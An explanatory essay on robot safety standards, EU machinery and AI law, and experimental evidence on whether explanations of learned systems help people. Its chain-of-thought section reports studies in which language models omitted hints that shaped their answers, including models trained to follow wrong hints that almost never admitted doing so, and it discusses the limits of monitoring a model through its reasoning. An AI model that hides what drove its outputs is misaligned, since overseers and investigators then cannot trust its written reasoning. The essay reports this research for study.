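ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, is meant to keep people from harm whether or not they can anticipate what the robot will do. *Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* describes the standard's approach as monitoring speed and distance when someone is nearby. A companion document, ISO/TS 15066, sets out four ways for people and robots to work together. Three keep people and robots apart with a fence or a minimum distance, and the robot stops if someone comes too close. The fourth lets them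 work closer together and limits physical harm, but does not ensure that people feel safe.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 64 cm in that time and the arm about 25 cm, so the arm must begin stopping when they are at least 89 cm apart, plus an allowance for measurement error. This distance is the same whether the arm is following the straight path or the exaggerated one. Like the runtime monitor that keeps an aircraft above a minimum altitude, this protection does not require anyone to understand what the machine is trying to do.

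A robot that must stay a minimum distance from workers keeps stopping. A worker who can tell where the arm is going can stay out of its way, so readable motion might speed up the work even where the minimum distance already makes it safe.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is closer to the subject. It grades transparency separately for users, bystanders, certifiers and accident investigators, among others. For users, the levels run from written instructions up to systems that can answer questions about why they did something or what they would do in another situation. A robot that answers such questions aloud could reach a high level even if people could not read its arm movements.

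### European law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, will replace a 2006 directive in January 2027. Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) gives the date as 14 January, but a correction to the regulation appears to have moved it to 20 January.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but according to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. This clearly covers a network that detects people and stops a robot arm, but probably not one that chooses how the arm reaches for a cup. The compulsory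 assessment could therefore miss the component that determines whether people can read the robot's movements.

The regulation's definitions also omit "self-evolving". A system that keeps learning in operation fits the ordinary meaning. It is less clear whether a frozen network does, and most networks that manufacturers might use for safety functions are frozen.

The regulation's ergonomics requirements appear to come closest to requiring readable behaviour. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way. Legible movement could help with this, but so could a screen or a spoken warning, and the requirement covers operators but not passers-by.

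The AI Act imposes broader duties on providers of high-risk systems. They must give users enough information to interpret the output, and must design the system so that people can oversee it, recognise its limits and stop it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The EU had postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management, had appeared by October.

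Robots may be exempt from even those duties. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion article, says that the 2026 amendments removed machinery and its AI safety components from the part of the Act that applies directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker, with no explanation or record of why. It calls for testing, traceable failures and human oversight. These measures would help an investigator or a safety representative more than the worker in front of the forklift.

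The Act's general transparency rules, most of which took effect on 2 August 2026, require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. A worker beside a robot arm usually knows this already, and still cannot tell from it which cup the arm is about to pick up.

None of these laws or standards appears to require legible motion as such, but the duty of human oversight could make it necessary in practice. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 60 cm in 0.6 seconds, which is too little time for somebody to read a message and press a button. An early movement that shows where the arm is going might be the only cue fast enough to use.

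A regulator who wanted to require legibility could use the experiments' method. Testers could show 60 people the first half of a movement and ask where the robot was going. If all 60 were right, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of similar observers would misread that movement. With a learned policy, they would have to repeat the test across many arrangements of objects, and again whenever the developer retrained the network.

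## Experiments on whether explanations help people

A worker can infer from a legible movement which cup a robot arm is reaching for, but not why it chose that cup. The Defense Science Board wanted machines that could also explain their behaviour, and EASA expects developers of learned systems to supply explanations for engineers and users. Both assume that explaining a learned system makes it safer to use. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, with mixed results.

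An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what drove the output, and useful if it helps somebody predict the system, correct it, or trust it the right amount. It can have one of these qualities without the other. The invented gear warning was silent at 50 feet because one unit outweighed the other, and that explanation is faithful but doesn't help a pilot. A placard reading "unreliable below 100 feet" could save the aircraft, even though it explains nothing about the network.

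### From gradient to heatmap

Many heatmaps start from the gradient. For each pixel, a computer calculates how much the network's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), describes several variants. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own brightness. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of pictures running from a blank one to the real one. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, so it highlights coarse patches instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient but discards negative values at each unit, which tends to give crisp pictures.

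The gear warning has only two inputs, so its "heatmap" has two cells:

```
a = max(0, 6g − h)
b = max(0, 2g − h)
score = a − 4b − 1
```

At 300 feet with the wheels up, only unit a is on. Raising h by 1 lowers the score by 1, and raising g by 1 raises it by 6. At 50 feet, unit b is on as well, so the gradient for height becomes −1 + 4 = 3 and the gradient for the wheels becomes 6 − 8 = −2. Guided backpropagation discards the −4 because it is negative, which leaves only the route through a.

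| Method | Height | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 300 ft | −1 | 6 |
| Gradient at 50 ft | 3 | −2 |
| Guided backpropagation at 300 ft | −1 | 6 |
| Guided backpropagation at 50 ft | −1 | 6 |

The plain gradient exposes the fault, because climbing should never make this warning more likely. Guided backpropagation gives the same picture whether the network warns or stays silent. That picture would also stay the same if an engineer changed the −4 to −2, which would repair the fault, or to −400.

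### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues looked for this kind of blindness in large networks. They took Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, so a faithful heatmap should have changed completely. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, hardly changed.

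With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several stages of scrambling. Somebody judging by eye would probably have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values had lost almost all resemblance to the original once the top layers were random. The outline stayed because the method multiplies by the picture, which puts the picture's shapes back into the map.

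In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes before training. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but classified new pictures no better than chance. Integrated gradients still outlined the digits, and an analyst could easily have taken its maps for legitimate explanations.

The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. A heatmap that outlines a runway may therefore show that the network used the runway, or it may only trace the runway's edges, as an edge detector would.

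The randomisation test has two weaknesses. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because structure from the input survives the scrambling. A high score therefore does not conclusively prove that a method ignores the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task. The test is good for rejecting bad methods, but a certifier could not accept a heatmap just because its method had passed.

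### Removing what the map highlights

Researchers can test a heatmap more directly by removing the parts of the image it highlights and checking whether the output changes. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) did this for seven heatmap methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed the most highlighted patches first, 5 per cent at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. The score below is roughly the average confidence across the removals, so a lower score means a more faithful map.

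| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches blocked inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When patches were painted black, the best methods barely beat random removal. The network had not been trained on scans with black squares, so the squares probably disrupted its output wherever they were placed. Blocking the patches inside the network avoids this problem and shows clear differences between the methods.

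Most of the maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed widely, so a radiologist could not have picked the faithful ones by eye. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. It still raises a problem for certification, because a developer who can choose how to remove the patches can choose the test that favours its own heatmap. An authority would therefore have to fix the test in advance.

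### Tools for looking inside language models

Interpretability researchers now study language models with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the scrambling test to these tools by training autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models.

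*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data built from 3,200 known features to test how many an autoencoder would find. In the more realistic of two settings, four leading designs all reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of its variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found mainly the features that occurred most often, which is discouraging for safety work, where rare features may matter most.

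The researchers then tested autoencoders on real language models, holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values so that those parts could learn little or nothing. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. The scores therefore cannot show that fully trained autoencoders find genuine features, although they may do so.

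### When a model writes out its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems treated the chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions were not due to brevity. When Anthropic rewarded models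 for following wrong hints, the models learned to follow them in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Other experiments give very different figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran 12 openly available models 41,832 times on 498 questions. The rate at which they described a cue's influence ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. Part of the spread is due to measurement, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

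Young also found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts contained words acknowledging the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. An operator who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements that an investigator could find in the log.

Some researchers think planted hints make written reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reports that when models had room to write more, the rate at which they mentioned the hints rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that complete faithfulness is an unnecessarily high standard. It treats the reasoning as a scratchpad, which may contain enough information for monitoring when a task is so hard that the model needs to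 write down its steps. Anthropic accepts that its own questions were too easy to require this. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

A factor that appears in the written reasoning is a good lead for an accident investigator, but the investigator can't rule out a factor just because it is missing. Even if the reasoning included 90 per cent of the influences, it would omit one in ten. These figures also come from multiple-choice questions, and the rate may differ for a model steering a truck.

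### A transparent model and a strange apartment

A simple enough model needs no separate explanation, because people can read the calculation itself. The calculation is guaranteed to be faithful to the model, so the only remaining question is whether seeing it helps people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied this question in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

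The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added the results. In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split at random into five groups. Four groups saw the same predictions for nearly every apartment, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

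People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They said they were slightly more confident in their model than people with the hidden eight-feature model were in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. On average, they would have done better by simply accepting its predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and was chosen to make the model overprice it. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored how unusual the combination was, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model made the best estimates, and people given a model with visible weights did worse than those given one with hidden weights.

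A repeat with 750 people and ordinary American prices gave similar results. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. Without the note, people busy with the weights had probably overlooked the bathrooms.

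The same transparency therefore made the model easier to predict and its mistakes harder to catch. The participants were amateurs paid a few dollars to price apartments, so they differ greatly from pilots, and the clearest result rests on one invented apartment. But the remedy carries over easily, because a note that an input is unusual serves the same purpose as a warning that a system has left its operational design domain. Such a note requires no explanation of the model.

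### DARPA's programme and the cost of checking

DARPA ran a research programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that its teams ran user studies with about 12,700 people, most of whom took part online without supervision. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations, but they performed better only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to matter, and the effort of interpreting the explanation could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

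That last finding seems to contradict the apartment experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) suggests how both could be right. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. In an easy maze, people could check the answer without help.

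By this account, a runway outline on a cockpit display is a good explanation because it is easy to check. The weights in the apartment model showed how it reached a price, but people could not use them to check whether the price was right.

### Drivers, pilots and robot teammates

Experiments on people who operate vehicles and robots are smaller. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some heard what the car was about to do ("car is braking"), some heard why ("obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. People who heard only what the car was doing drove badly. Those who heard both drove most safely but disliked the combined message, and drivers preferred to hear only the reason. A manufacturer that chose the message by customer satisfaction would therefore have picked a less safe one. The reason was a short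 statement about the road, not the car's software, and a driver could check it by looking up.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of support with 32 professional pilots making decisions about diverting to another airport. One recommended an airport, and the other supplied relevant information continuously during the flight. The continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. These pilots, at least, seem to have benefited from early information in a way they could not have from a reason attached to a finished recommendation.

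In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues had people build things with an AI teammate in the game Minecraft. Information about how the teammate made its decisions helped novices, although it also burdened them. Experts did worse with it, apparently because the effort of attending to it outweighed the benefit. If trained operators respond like these experts, an explanation display that helps newcomers in tests might slow down the people who use it every day.

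These experiments measured driving in a simulator, decision times and progress in a game, but not accidents. Those measures are reasonable substitutes, but they leave the original assumption about safety only partly tested.

### Replace the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes uses instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she points out that a separate explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

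Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She cites three short rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones, so a person can see which resemblance produced the answer.

The results of scrambling the weights support Rudin's argument about faithfulness. The apartment experiments are the strongest evidence against the hope that readable models will protect users from mistakes, because readers of a perfectly transparent model missed a large one. Rudin could fairly answer that a designer with a week to study the apartment model's weights would notice that nothing limits the value of extra bathrooms. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as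 ages and convictions. A camera supplies millions of pixel values that mean nothing individually, and a network's measure of similarity between two pictures may not match a person's.

### Demonstrate that it works

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like those who would approve driverless cars by their record, he points to treatments that worked before anybody could explain them, such as aspirin. Medicine also has a long history of plausible explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation, and that insisting on explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system. He would still require developers to validate a system for its intended use and setting.

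In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A readable model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The opaque models had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data.

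London's supporters can correctly reply that predicting deaths under existing care and deciding who needs care are different uses, and that the developers would have to validate the second use separately. But validating it on patients could mean wrongly sending some of them home, whereas reading the model revealed the problem without harming anyone.

### Explanation as certification evidence

A third group of researchers would use explanations as part of the evidence for certification. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue that explanations let people audit automated systems and hold them to account. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists seven families of evidence that a safety case can use, including tests, formal methods, field data and "mechanistic" evidence about a model's internal workings.

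One objection to the proposal is that certifiers would be accepting evidence from tools that often fail when they are tested themselves. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation, and Lee and colleagues accept that arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large networks. The proposal is more convincing if explanations are used to suggest tests, as when a heatmap leads engineers to try a runway detector at airfields without approach lights. The test results count as evidence whether or not the heatmap was faithful. If the heatmap suggests no tests, however, the engineers have learned very little, because it may have missed a problem.

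### What experiments could settle

Rudin's claim about accuracy can be tested directly. For any task, one team can build the best interpretable model it can, another can build the best opaque one, and they can compare the two on the same data. The result may well differ between loan applications and camera images.

Experiments can also show whether an explanation tool helps people find faults, provided the researchers know what the faults are. They could deliberately train a runway detector to rely on approach lights, then compare how often engineers find the fault with and without the tool. Experiments on certifiers appear to be rare, although their judgement matters most here. If half of certifiers would find the planted fault unaided and 70 per cent would find it with the tool, a study would need about 93 certifiers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference,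 which may be more specialists than any authority could spare.

Experiments cannot determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a model that people can understand. If an interpretable pedestrian detector missed two people in 10,000 and an opaque detector missed only one, London's argument would favour the opaque detector. A regulator might still prefer the interpretable one because engineers could find and fix its mistakes sooner, and experiments could measure how much sooner. Whether an injured pedestrian is owed an explanation as well as a low accident rate is a question about fairness, and the answer does not depend on how well heatmaps work.
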